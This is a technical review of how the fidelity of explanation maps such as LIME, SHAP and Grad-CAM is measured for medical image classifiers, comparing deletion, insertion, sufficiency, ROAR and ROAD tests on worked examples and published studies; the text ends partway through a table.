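Researchers publish at least six different quantities under the name "fidelity" or "faithfulness". A high score is good for some of them and bad for others. Several also favour LIME or SHAP, because the favoured method computes its map by optimising the same quantity or a similar one.

A small example shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose an X-ray has three regions, of which A and B each contain a lesion and C is irrelevant. The classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one lesion is visible and 0.1 if neither is. SHAP divides the rise of 0.8 equally between the lesions, so its scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. An unweighted linear fit to all eight possible masks, which is a simplified form of LIME, gives the same scores. The resulting map looks sensible because it gives the lesions equal weight and region C none.

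In the formulas below, φᵢ is the map's score for region i, R is a set of regions, and f is the classifier's prediction. The prediction is f(all) for the complete image, f(none) when a fill covers every region, f(without R) when the fill covers only the regions in R, and f(only R) when it covers all the other regions.

### The fit of the surrogate model

LIME explains a classifier with a linear formula, so an obvious check is whether the formula predicts the classifier's output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating this on the masked copies of the image and showing the result to the user. The usual statistic is R²:

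R² = 1 − Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) × (f(z) − m)²

As before, z is a mask, g(z) is the formula's estimate and π(z) is the weight of the copy. Here, m is the weighted average of the predictions. A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and one that always gives m has an R² of 0.

In the two-lesion example, the unweighted fit estimates 0.3 with no lesion visible, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with two, while the classifier outputs 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Every estimate is off by 0.2, and R² is 0.67. No other linear formula does better, because the second lesion adds nothing once the first is visible, and a linear formula cannot represent that. A low R² may therefore result from how the classifier behaves rather than from a badly run explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image.

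LIME has an advantage on R² because it chooses its coefficients to minimise the top sum in the formula, subject to a penalty for complexity. In this example SHAP has the same coefficients, but its constant is 0.1, the prediction for the fully hidden image. Its estimates are exact when no lesion or both lesions are visible and wrong by 0.4 when one is, which gives an R² of only 0.33. The two maps are identical, and their R² scores differ only because of the constant, which neither map shows. Grad-CAM has no R² because it does not fit a formula to masked copies.

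A high R² can also result from using too few masks. An ordinary linear fit with 50 superpixels and 100 masks reaches an R² of about 0.5 even if the predictions are random noise. With 1,000 masks, it is about 0.05. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating R² on masks that were not used in the fit.

### Adding the scores back up

Another version of fidelity compares the classifier's output with the total of the scores:

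reconstruction = 1 − | f(all) − (c + Σ φᵢ) |

Here c is the method's constant. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect. SHAP adds 0.4, 0.4 and 0 to its constant of 0.1, which gives exactly the prediction of 0.9, so it scores 1. The linear fit has the same map but a constant of 0.3, so its total is 1.1 and it scores 0.8.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, points out that any method whose scores add up to the output by design passes this check trivially, while other methods score lower. SHAP passes trivially if the software computes the Shapley values exactly. Grad-CAM does not, because its scores show relative strength and software often rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

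Perfect reconstruction is also weak evidence that a map identifies the regions that matter. A map that assigned the full 0.8 to the irrelevant region C and nothing to the lesions would still add up to 0.9.

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME with TreeSHAP, a SHAP variant for tree-based models, though on tables of patient data rather than images. Both methods were used to explain the predictions of a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, trained on four public health datasets. On the reconstruction measure, averaged over the test records, SHAP scored 1.000 on every dataset and LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.89.

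Qureshi and colleagues say that SHAP's score of 1.000 is expected, because TreeSHAP reproduces the output of a tree-based model by design, and so it is not a decisive win over LIME. LIME also had fewer terms to work with, with about ten features in its explanations compared with 15 to 25 on average in SHAP's at the same cut-off.

The same study reports a second kind of fidelity, the share of records for which the reconstructed probability leads to the same diagnosis as the classifier's. On the diabetic retinopathy data, LIME scored 0.83 for reconstruction but only 0.54 for agreement on the diagnosis, which is only slightly better than random guessing. A small error in a probability can change the diagnosis if the probability is close to the threshold. Papers that report only one of these scores as "fidelity" could therefore give very different impressions of LIME.

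### Predicting the effect of a removal

A map can also serve as a set of predictions about what will happen when someone hides part of the image. The simplest test hides one region at a time and calculates the correlation, across regions, between

φᵢ and f(all) − f(without i)

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. In the two-lesion example it is undefined, because a correlation requires both quantities to vary and the drop in the prediction is zero for all three regions. Hiding either lesion leaves the other visible, so the prediction stays at 0.9, and hiding region C doesn't change it either.

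Pneumonia in both lungs or several metastases in one organ may give a classifier redundant evidence, so that no single region affects its output. If the software returns missing values for these images, dropping them can bias a study's average, which then covers only images where a single region does affect the output.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe a version by Bhatt and colleagues that removes random sets of a fixed size and correlates the fall in the prediction with the sum of the scores in each set. For sets of two in the example, removing both lesions lowers the prediction by 0.8, and their scores add up to 0.8. Removing either of the other pairs leaves the prediction unchanged, and the scores in each pair add up to 0.4. These points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is exactly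 1, whereas it was undefined for sets of one.

When regions are hidden one at a time, the correlation favours leave-one-out, because its scores are the resulting falls in the prediction. It therefore always gets 1 when the correlation is defined. LIME comes closer to leave-one-out with a narrow kernel, so its kernel width can affect its score. Grad-CAM can still score well because a correlation ignores the scale of the scores, but it is at a disadvantage when hiding a region raises the prediction, since its map has no negative values to represent this.

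Infidelity is a stricter variant that compares the sizes as well:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢ − (f(all) − f(without R)) )²

The sum is over the regions in R, and the average is over many choices of R. Lower infidelity is better, which a table headed "fidelity" can obscure. When one region is removed at a time, the sensible map in the example has an infidelity of 0.11, while a blank map has a perfect 0 because hiding any single region doesn't change the model's output.

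*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a result by Yeh and colleagues that, for any given set of removals, the map with the lowest infidelity solves a least-squares problem. A method that fits its scores to the same removals therefore has an advantage. LIME and Kernel SHAP are both weighted least-squares fits, so their settings determine how close they come to that minimum. Grad-CAM's infidelity score depends on how the researcher rescales its map before measuring it.

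### Removing and revealing regions in order

Many image studies use only the order of the regions on the map. The basic quantity is comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues defined for text:

comprehensiveness = f(all) − f(without R)

R contains the regions that the map ranks highest, and a larger fall is better. In the example, removing only the top region gives a fall of 0, which makes the map look like a complete failure, but removing the top two gives a fall of 0.8, the largest possible.

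A deletion test avoids fixing the number of regions in advance. If Rₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked regions and the test has K steps, the common scores are:

- deletion = (1/K) × Σ f(without Rₖ), where lower is better
- AOPC = (1/K) × Σ ( f(all) − f(without Rₖ) ), where higher is better
- insertion = (1/K) × Σ f(only Rₖ), where higher is better

When both metrics use the same removal steps and fill, AOPC equals f(all) minus the deletion score. In the example, the prediction is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after successive removals, so deletion is 0.37 and AOPC is 0.53, which add up to 0.9. If a paper explains one classifier on one set of images and a method wins on deletion, it must also win on AOPC, so the second win is not additional evidence.

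This redundancy does not affect insertion in the same way. A map that ranks lesion A first, the irrelevant region second and lesion B last has a worse deletion score, 0.63, because the prediction holds until lesion B is removed. Its insertion score is still 0.9, the best possible, because lesion A alone is enough to restore the prediction. This is one reason a classifier's maps can do better on one test and worse on the other, as happened in the brain tumour experiment by Akter and colleagues.

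Both tests ignore the size of the scores. A map with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 gets the same result as one with 0.9, 0.02 and 0. Researchers can therefore compare Grad-CAM with SHAP without rescaling either, but the tests can't show whether a score of 0.4 means what it appears to mean.

LIME and Kernel SHAP have an advantage if the test removes the same superpixels and uses the same fill as they did, because they have already measured the effect of similar removals. Grad-CAM doesn't have this advantage because it never hides any part of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of fill also strongly affects how deletion and insertion tests rank attribution methods.

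A researcher can also design a method to score well on the chosen test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network to produce maps that maximise the insertion score. On average, it beat existing methods on faithfulness, measured by insertion and deletion. Because the network was trained to maximise one of these scores, that result alone is weak evidence that the maps are better in other respects. Møller and colleagues also tested the maps' stability and whether they change when the classifier's internal values are randomised.

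Their formula for deletion keeps the highest-ranked features until the end, whereas the usual deletion test removes them first. With the same fill, their version is the insertion curve read backwards with each value subtracted from 1, so the two areas add up to 1. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "deletion" alone which features a paper removes first or whether a higher score is better.

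Møller and colleagues also point out that a single ranking gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains all the smaller best sets. Suppose one region raises the prediction to 0.5 by itself, while two others raise it to 0.9 together but do nothing separately. The best single region is the first, and the best pair is the other two. No ranking can put the first region in first place and the other two in the top two places, so even an ideal map loses points at some step.

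### Keeping only the important regions

The opposite of comprehensiveness is sufficiency, which hides everything except the regions that the map marks as important:

sufficiency = f(all) − f(only R)

For sufficiency, a smaller fall is better. In the example, keeping only the top region leaves the prediction at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Comprehensiveness for the same region is also 0, but on that measure 0 is the score of a useless map. Both quantities are a "drop in confidence", so if a paper uses this phrase without specifying which regions were hidden, readers can't tell whether a larger or smaller drop is better.

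Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, use sufficiency under the name "fidelity". SMILE is a diagnostic system that selects a limited number of patches and bases its prediction on them. The study compared its built-in explanations with LIME and SHAP on two datasets. The figures are the average falls in the predicted probability, in per cent, when only the important regions remain:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
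|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 CT scans | 36.4 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Glaucoma images | 12.0 | 15.1 | 9.2 |

A reader who assumes that higher fidelity is better would put SHAP first and SMILE last, the reverse of the actual result.

Another weakness of the comparison with SMILE is that LIME and SHAP explained a different classifier, which used the same image-processing components but had no built-in patch selection. SMILE learned to make predictions from selected patches, so an image with most patches missing resembles its training inputs but not those of the other classifier. Part of SMILE's lead may come from this difference in training rather than from better explanations.

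The gap between LIME and SHAP does not have this problem, since both explained the same classifier. LIME did better on both datasets, whereas SHAP had higher fidelity scores on every dataset in the study by Qureshi and colleagues. The two results would not contradict each other even if the data, classifiers and settings had been the same, because one study measured whether the scores add up and the other measured whether the selected regions are enough to support the prediction.

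Sufficiency favours maps that keep more of the image. A map that marks everything as important has a perfect score of 0, so a fair test keeps the same area for every method. Otherwise, Grad-CAM's broad highlights would have an advantage over a SHAP map with scattered pixels. If researchers rank regions by absolute value, as da Silva's Deep SHAP maps would require, they may also keep regions with large negative scores. These regions are evidence against the diagnosis, so keeping them lowers the prediction. Grad-CAM avoids this because its map leaves such evidence out.

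### The ratio of perturbed to original confidence

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Transparent and Interpretable AI Model for Medical Image Classifications*, compared Grad-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients on four networks and five sets of medical images. They defined fidelity as a ratio:

F = Cₐ / Cₒ

Cₒ is the network's original confidence in its top diagnosis. Cₐ is its confidence after an "adversarial perturbation", a term that usually means a small change designed to mislead a network. F lies between 0 and 1, and Wen and colleagues take a value near 1 as a sign of a faithful explanation.

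Neither term in the formula depends on the attribution map. As written, F measures the classifier's robustness, so it should be the same for every explanation method applied to that classifier under the same perturbation. Yet the three methods scored differently in the study. SHAP scored above 0.856 on the COVID-19 images with two of the networks, ahead of the other two methods. Either the map determines which parts of the image change, in a step the formula omits, or the perturbations differed for some other reason.

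The missing step also determines whether a high or low ratio is better. If the perturbation changes the regions that the map marks as important, a faithful map should bring the ratio close to 0, and a value near 1 suggests that the map missed what mattered. If the perturbation changes everything else, a faithful map should keep the ratio close to 1. The published definition does not specify which regions are perturbed, so the scores cannot support a ranking of the methods. In the two-lesion example, the ratio is 1 whether the top region is the only one hidden or the only one left.

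### Matching the measure to the use of the map

The table below lists the scores for the single map in the two-lesion example. The last column shows which methods or maps start the experiment with an advantage.

| Measure | Better | Score in the example | Favoured by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear formula | Higher | 0.67 for the linear fit, 0.33 for SHAP | LIME |
| Reconstruction | Higher | 1 for SHAP, 0.8 for the linear fit | SHAP |
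| Correlation, one region removed | Higher | Undefined | Leave-one-out |
| Correlation, two regions removed | Higher | 1 | Fits to similar removals |
| Infidelity, one region removed | Lower | 0.11 | Leave-one-out |
| Comprehensiveness, top region | Higher | 0 | LIME and Kernel SHAP, with matching patches and fill |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.37 | The same |
| AOPC | Higher | 0.53 | The same |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.9 | The same, and methods trained on the score |
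| Sufficiency, top region | Lower | 0 | Maps that keep a larger area |
| Ratio of confidences | Unclear unless the paper says what it perturbed | 1 | Depends on the perturbation |

Such disagreements can also have causes other than redundant lesions. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different map of the same prediction. Their example has four features, and adding a feature never lowers the output. The map with perfect infidelity scored worst on the other two measures. For sufficiency, only the top two features are kept, and a smaller fall in the prediction is better. The prediction fell by 0.95 for this map, compared with 0.65 and 0.70 for the other two. For comprehensiveness, the top two features are removed, and a larger fall is better. The prediction fell by 0.70 for this map, compared with 0.75 and 0.95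 for the others. The map with the best sufficiency score came second on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures capture different quantities, rather than one quantity imperfectly. The general requirement that an explanation describe the classifier accurately does not specify how to interpret the explanation. People can read a map as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of important regions. A larger sample of images makes the score on each measure more precise but does not make the measures agree, so the choice of measure has to depend on how people will use the map.

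Comprehensiveness or a deletion test suits a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier depends on a metal token, because both measure how the output changes when the token is removed. Sufficiency is more relevant if the software shows a radiologist one highlighted area as the basis for a diagnosis, provided that the test keeps exactly that area. A developer who reads a score of 0.3 as "this patch adds 0.3 to the probability" needs infidelity, because testing how patches are ranked cannot confirm the number. R² and reconstruction can show whether LIME or SHAP ran properly, but they are poor grounds for ranking one method above the other.

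Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are more informative together than separately. In the two-lesion example, both are 0 for the top region, although hiding the whole image lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.1. This means that either the top region or the rest of the image is enough on its own to support the prediction. A study that reported only comprehensiveness would count the map as a failure.

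## Removing parts of an image to test a map

Deletion and insertion tests, like most other measures that compare predictions, hide part of an image behind a fill. They rely on the fill removing evidence without adding any. But a black square or a blurred patch is unlike anything in the classifier's training images, so the prediction may fall because of the fill rather than because the tissue underneath is hidden.

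### Predictions that fall for the wrong reason

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with a network that classified 76.7% of a large set of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced, and these reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

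In a medical image, the fill that replaces a removed region can also look like a sign of disease. Air is the darkest thing on a CT scan, so a black patch in the lung resembles an air pocket, and one in the abdomen resembles gas that has leaked from the bowel. A deletion test with a black fill might therefore raise an emphysema classifier's prediction even while removing the tissue the classifier relied on. On a chest X-ray, a white patch can look like fluid or infection. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* that blurring, noise and grey fills can all introduce implausible tissue or apparent signs of disease. They therefore left methods that rely on such fills out of their own comparison on mammograms.

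Fills that look less strange may hide less of the image's information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour, as LIME's software does by default, changed the prediction less than filling them all with the same colour. The gap grew with the number of superpixels, because smaller superpixels are more uniform, so their average colour is closer to the original.

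The classifier's training also affects how disruptive a fill is. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested two networks with the same architecture. One lost confidence quickly as average-coloured patches covered random parts of a photograph. The other, which had been trained on many kinds of altered images, still predicted the correct class when most of the photograph was hidden. A deletion test that works reasonably well for one hospital's classifier can therefore work badly for another's.

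### How the removal can favour one method

LIME and SHAP gain an advantage when the deletion test uses the same fill they do, and this can decide which map scores higher. Suppose a classifier adds up brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, with a weight of 0.5 for patch A and 0.25 for patch B. A has a brightness of 0.6 and B of 0.9. Blacking out A lowers the output by 0.30 and blacking out B lowers it by 0.225, so a LIME or SHAP map made with a black fill ranks A first. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, the output falls by 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, so the map ranks B first. If the deletion test uses black, the black-fill map scores higher, with an AOPC of 0.41 against 0.38. If the test uses grey, the grey-fill map scores higher, with 0.13 against 0.10.

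Each map is correct for the fill used to make it. Blücher and colleagues point out that Shapley values and deletion tests require the same choices about how to remove parts of an image, so an arbitrary choice in one carries over to the other.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) corrects RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, by giving less weight to altered images that look unfamiliar to the classifier. On one network, the correction improved RISE's deletion score by 14% in an ordinary test and by 25% in a test that used the same correction. On another, the gains were 7% and 16%. The corrected test may be more accurate, but part of the extra gain may come from using the same correction in both the method and the test.

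The fill can also reverse the ranking of gradient-based methods. Blücher and colleagues compared integrated gradients with two other methods that trace a prediction back through the network. When they removed the most important regions first, integrated gradients ranked first if pieces of other training images filled the gaps, but last if a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled them. Removing the least important regions first reversed both results.

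The size of the removed unit matters because removing scattered pixels affects a classifier differently from removing a solid block. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed parts of bird photographs without using the classifier to choose them, then trained new networks on the altered photographs. With half of each photograph missing, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. With 90% missing, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for a rectangle. A network trained on such images can learn to recognize birds despite scattered gaps, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

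If the classifier is not retrained, removing scattered pixels lowers its prediction much more than removing contiguous blocks. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random masks to show that isolated missing pixels lower the prediction regardless of the information they carried. A test that removes single pixels without retraining can therefore give the speckled maps of Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP fidelity scores that are too high. Removing blocks suits Grad-CAM and LIME, whose scores already cover whole areas, but it requires combining the SHAP scores within each block, where positive and negative scores may cancel out.

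Researchers must also decide how much to remove, and in what steps. In a test described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first, but its curve then levelled off, so it would rank higher in a study that stopped early than in one that continued. The review presents the early fall as a warning, because removing those few pixels created adversarial examples, which look almost unchanged but mislead the network.

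Removing pixels in large steps can hide differences in how maps rank them. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so a 5% step removes about 2,500. If a lesion covers 2% of the image, a map that ranks it first gets the same score as a map that ranks an equally large patch of background ahead of it, because the first step removes both regions.

### Four ways of removing tissue from breast MRI scans

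The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much these choices matter on medical images. It used 1,022 single-breast scans from a public challenge dataset, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier was a transformer that processes each slice of the scan separately and then combines the slices. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for malignant lesions and 0.69 for each of the other two classes.

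Two of the seven methods use only attention weights. Last-layer Attention shows how strongly the class token draws on each patch in the final block, and Attention Rollout combines these weights across all blocks. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use gradients, which tie the map to a particular diagnosis. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The researchers converted each method's map into one score per patch, then removed patches in steps of 5%.

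The study compared four ways of removing a patch. Two filled it with black or white, using values 10 standard deviations below or above the average, far outside the range of real scans. A third filled it with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, uses no fill and instead blocks the patch inside the transformer so that the rest of the network cannot use it. The table shows the average deletion scores (lower is better) for the methods that explain a particular diagnosis.

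| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM beat the random map by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with the black fill. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random with the black fill. All the black-fill scores are close to 0.33, the average probability for three possible diagnoses. This suggests that the first few black patches disrupted the classifier so badly that the order of removal hardly mattered.

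The changes in rank are less certain than this loss of contrast. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swapped places at the top, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap under every strategy. GMAR's position is unclear because the paper gives two scores for what appears to be the same test, one better than HiResCAM's and one worse.

The ranking also changed with the amount removed, though the gaps were again small. Grad-SAM was slightly ahead of HiResCAM over the whole deletion test with attention masking. Over the first 30% of the patches, HiResCAM overtook Grad-SAM (0.133 against 0.142), and Gradient Attention Rollout overtook Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117).

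Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four options. It leaves the remaining pixels unchanged and introduces no artificial tissue. But it works only for transformers, and a classifier trained only on complete scans may still respond oddly when patches are missing.

The researchers also addressed a second source of unfairness. A map based only on attention is the same for all three diagnoses, whereas Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each one. A deletion test tracks the probability of one diagnosis, so Grad-CAM's map for that diagnosis contains relevant information that an attention map lacks. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers made a general version of each gradient-based map by averaging its maps for the three diagnoses. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a diagnosis both counted.

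Most of the differences then shrank. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind Last-layer Attention at 0.407 and Attention Rollout at 0.413. HiResCAM's score barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Part of Grad-CAM's original lead therefore came from making maps for a specific diagnosis. The averaging may also have damaged its maps in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that their method is the best way to build a general map.

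Poolpol and colleagues' results come from one task and one moderately accurate classifier. They rightly argue that a faithful map should describe even a poor classifier, but low accuracy complicates the test. The predicted diagnosis was wrong in 43% of the test scans, and for those scans, a test that tracks the probability of the predicted diagnosis would measure something different from one that tracks the probability of the correct diagnosis.

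### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researcher replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a fill value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Retraining should prevent errors that occur only because the fill was absent from the training data. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map.

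Retraining the model after removing features was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The test deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

In ROAR tests on three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, although all three had seemed to work when tested without retraining. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did much better. The experiment did not include LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM.

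Retraining networks after removing pixels takes considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues removed five different shares of the pixels and trained five networks for each share to average out random variation. Comparing LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM this way would take 75 training runs, plus 50 for two control maps. It would also require a map for every training image, which is slow for LIME and Kernel SHAP.

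A deeper problem is that ROAR tests new classifiers. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reveals more about whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than about one particular model. A faithful map of the pneumonia classifier that relies on a hospital's metal token would lead the researcher to remove the token. The retrained network could learn to use the lungs instead. Its accuracy might hardly fall, which would give the faithful map a poor score.

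A retrained network can also learn the answer from the shape or position of the removed areas. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the outlines of the removed areas, with no image content. On a set of small photographs it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The same could happen with X-rays of collapsed lungs. If a good map always leads to a black area over the collapsed lung, a retrained network can tell which lung has collapsed from the position of that area. Accuracy then stays high, and the good map gets a poor score.

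### Filling the gaps without retraining

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed area hard to recognise and leaves the classifier unchanged. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

Some of the neighbouring pixels may be missing too, so the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the pattern.

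The researchers tested ROAD on eight methods, all variants of two gradient methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. With a fixed fill and no retraining, the ranking from removing the most important pixels first was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from removing the least important first (a rank correlation of 0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.58. The rankings with and without retraining were also very similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

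Interpolation works better for small gaps than for large ones. Over a wide area of textured breast tissue, it produces a smooth patch that would not appear in a real scan. If the removed area covers only the centre of a tumour, interpolation copies brightness inwards from the tumour's rim and may restore some of the evidence that was removed.

Both ROAR and ROAD tend to give blurry maps better scores. Song and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a new version at a 2026 workshop, blurred existing maps and reran the tests. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Since the blurring step did not use the classifier or the image, it could not add information about either. It may have averaged out errors in noisy maps, so some of the improvement could be genuine. But the experiment with scattered pixels and rectangles shows that shape alone can have a large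 effect on the scores.

This bias matters when comparing SHAP with Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. Removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Deep SHAP did not lower accuracy, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at first, but about as well once the researchers smoothed its maps. Smoothing the Deep SHAP maps too would show how much of their larger deficit is also due to a lack of smoothness. In the study by Song and colleagues, blurring did not consistently improve Grad-CAM's scores, probably because its maps are already coarse. They recommend publishing a measure of each map's smoothness next to its score.

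### Fine-tuning on masked images

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) keep some of the benefit of retraining without training a new network for each method. They continue training one copy of the classifier on images with random parts missing, then use that copy to evaluate every method. The missing parts do not depend on any map, so their shape cannot reveal the diagnosis.

The test then removes a random selection of pixels from the region that the map ranks highest, and never removes more of the image than the fine-tuning did:

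share of the image removed = the smaller of α × s and β

Here s is the share of the image in the highest-ranked region, α is the fraction of that region the researcher wants to remove, and β is the largest share of the image removed in fine-tuning. If the region covers 40% of the image, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the test removes 10% of the image instead of 20%.

To check the procedure, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps, so they knew in advance how the maps should rank. The table shows how well each test recovered this ranking when it removed the most important pixels first. A score of 1 means the ranking was correct, and −1 means it was exactly reversed.

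| Test | CIFAR-100 photographs | Tiny-ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisiest Grad-CAM maps highest, the opposite of what we would expect if it favored smooth maps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shape of the removed area leaked information, or that some of the retraining went wrong. The direction of ROAR's bias is therefore hard to predict. When the researchers removed the least important pixels first, all four tests ranked the maps correctly on both datasets.

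F-Fidelity tests a fine-tuned copy, which is not exactly the classifier a hospital would use. ROAR has the same limitation to a greater degree. Zheng and colleagues advise first measuring the classifier's accuracy with different shares of the input missing, then deciding whether to fine-tune. If accuracy stays high, a simple removal test may be enough, as it was for their text classifiers.

### Generated healthy tissue

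In medical images, a natural replacement for a lesion is the healthy tissue that might have been there instead. Major and colleagues trained a network on healthy mammograms to fill holes so that they matched the surrounding breast. They checked whether the fill disturbed a classifier that detects masses. The classifier's AUC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 after the network replaced patches of healthy tissue, and 0.83 after it replaced tissue inside the masses.

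The fall of 0.01 for healthy tissue is reassuring, and any study can run the same check on its own fill. The fall to 0.83 is harder to interpret. The classifier could still detect many of the masses, either because parts of them remained or because it also relied on the surrounding tissue.

This remedy requires a separate generator for each type of scan, and enough healthy images to train it. A generator that has seen only healthy tissue is also of little use for explaining a "no lesion" prediction, since it replaces healthy tissue with more healthy tissue. Blücher and colleagues found that general-purpose generators may paint in an object from another class, so that the prediction changes because of the new object rather than the removal.

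### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy, which is to remove regions in both orders and use the difference. If a fill lowers the prediction merely by looking strange, it does so whether the most or the least important regions go first, and subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the effect. With the same fill and steps, removing the least important regions first produces the insertion curve in reverse, so the combined score is simply

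insertion score − deletion score

A random map should score about 0. In tests on photographs, this score ranked the methods consistently across 40 combinations of fill, patches and network, while the separate scores did not.

The breast MRI study reports both scores for attention masking. The difference between them is 0.30 for Grad-CAM, 0.29 for Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.17 for HiResCAM and −0.01 for the random map. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-SAM on deletion alone but does better on this combined measure (0.17 against 0.11). Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are still too close to rank.

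## Testing the measures where the right answer is known

On a real scan, nobody knows which pixels the classifier relied on, so a study can show that two fidelity measures disagree but not which is right. To address this, researchers add the decisive evidence to the images, train a classifier on them and check whether each method's map highlights it. The same images can test a fidelity measure, which should give better scores to maps that highlight the added evidence than to maps that miss it.

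### Shapes on textured backgrounds

In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) compared 13 methods on images of simple shapes. They calculated each image's label from visual features, such as how often a shape appears, using weights they had chosen. The correct map shows where each shape is and how much it counts towards the label. The background was a pattern of black and white lines in one dataset, a single wood texture in another, and any of 5,640 textures in the third. A convolutional network predicted the labels almost perfectly on all three datasets, so they assumed that it relied on the shapes.

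The researchers compared each map with the correct one in two ways. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other, as if importance were soil, so 0 is perfect. The overlap score scales both maps to a total of 1 and sums the smaller value at each pixel, so 1 is perfect. The table shows LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM with their default settings, along with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it traces the prediction back to the pixels.

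| Method | Lines: distance | Lines: overlap | Wood: distance | Wood: overlap | Varied textures: distance | Varied textures: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.313 | 0.029 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
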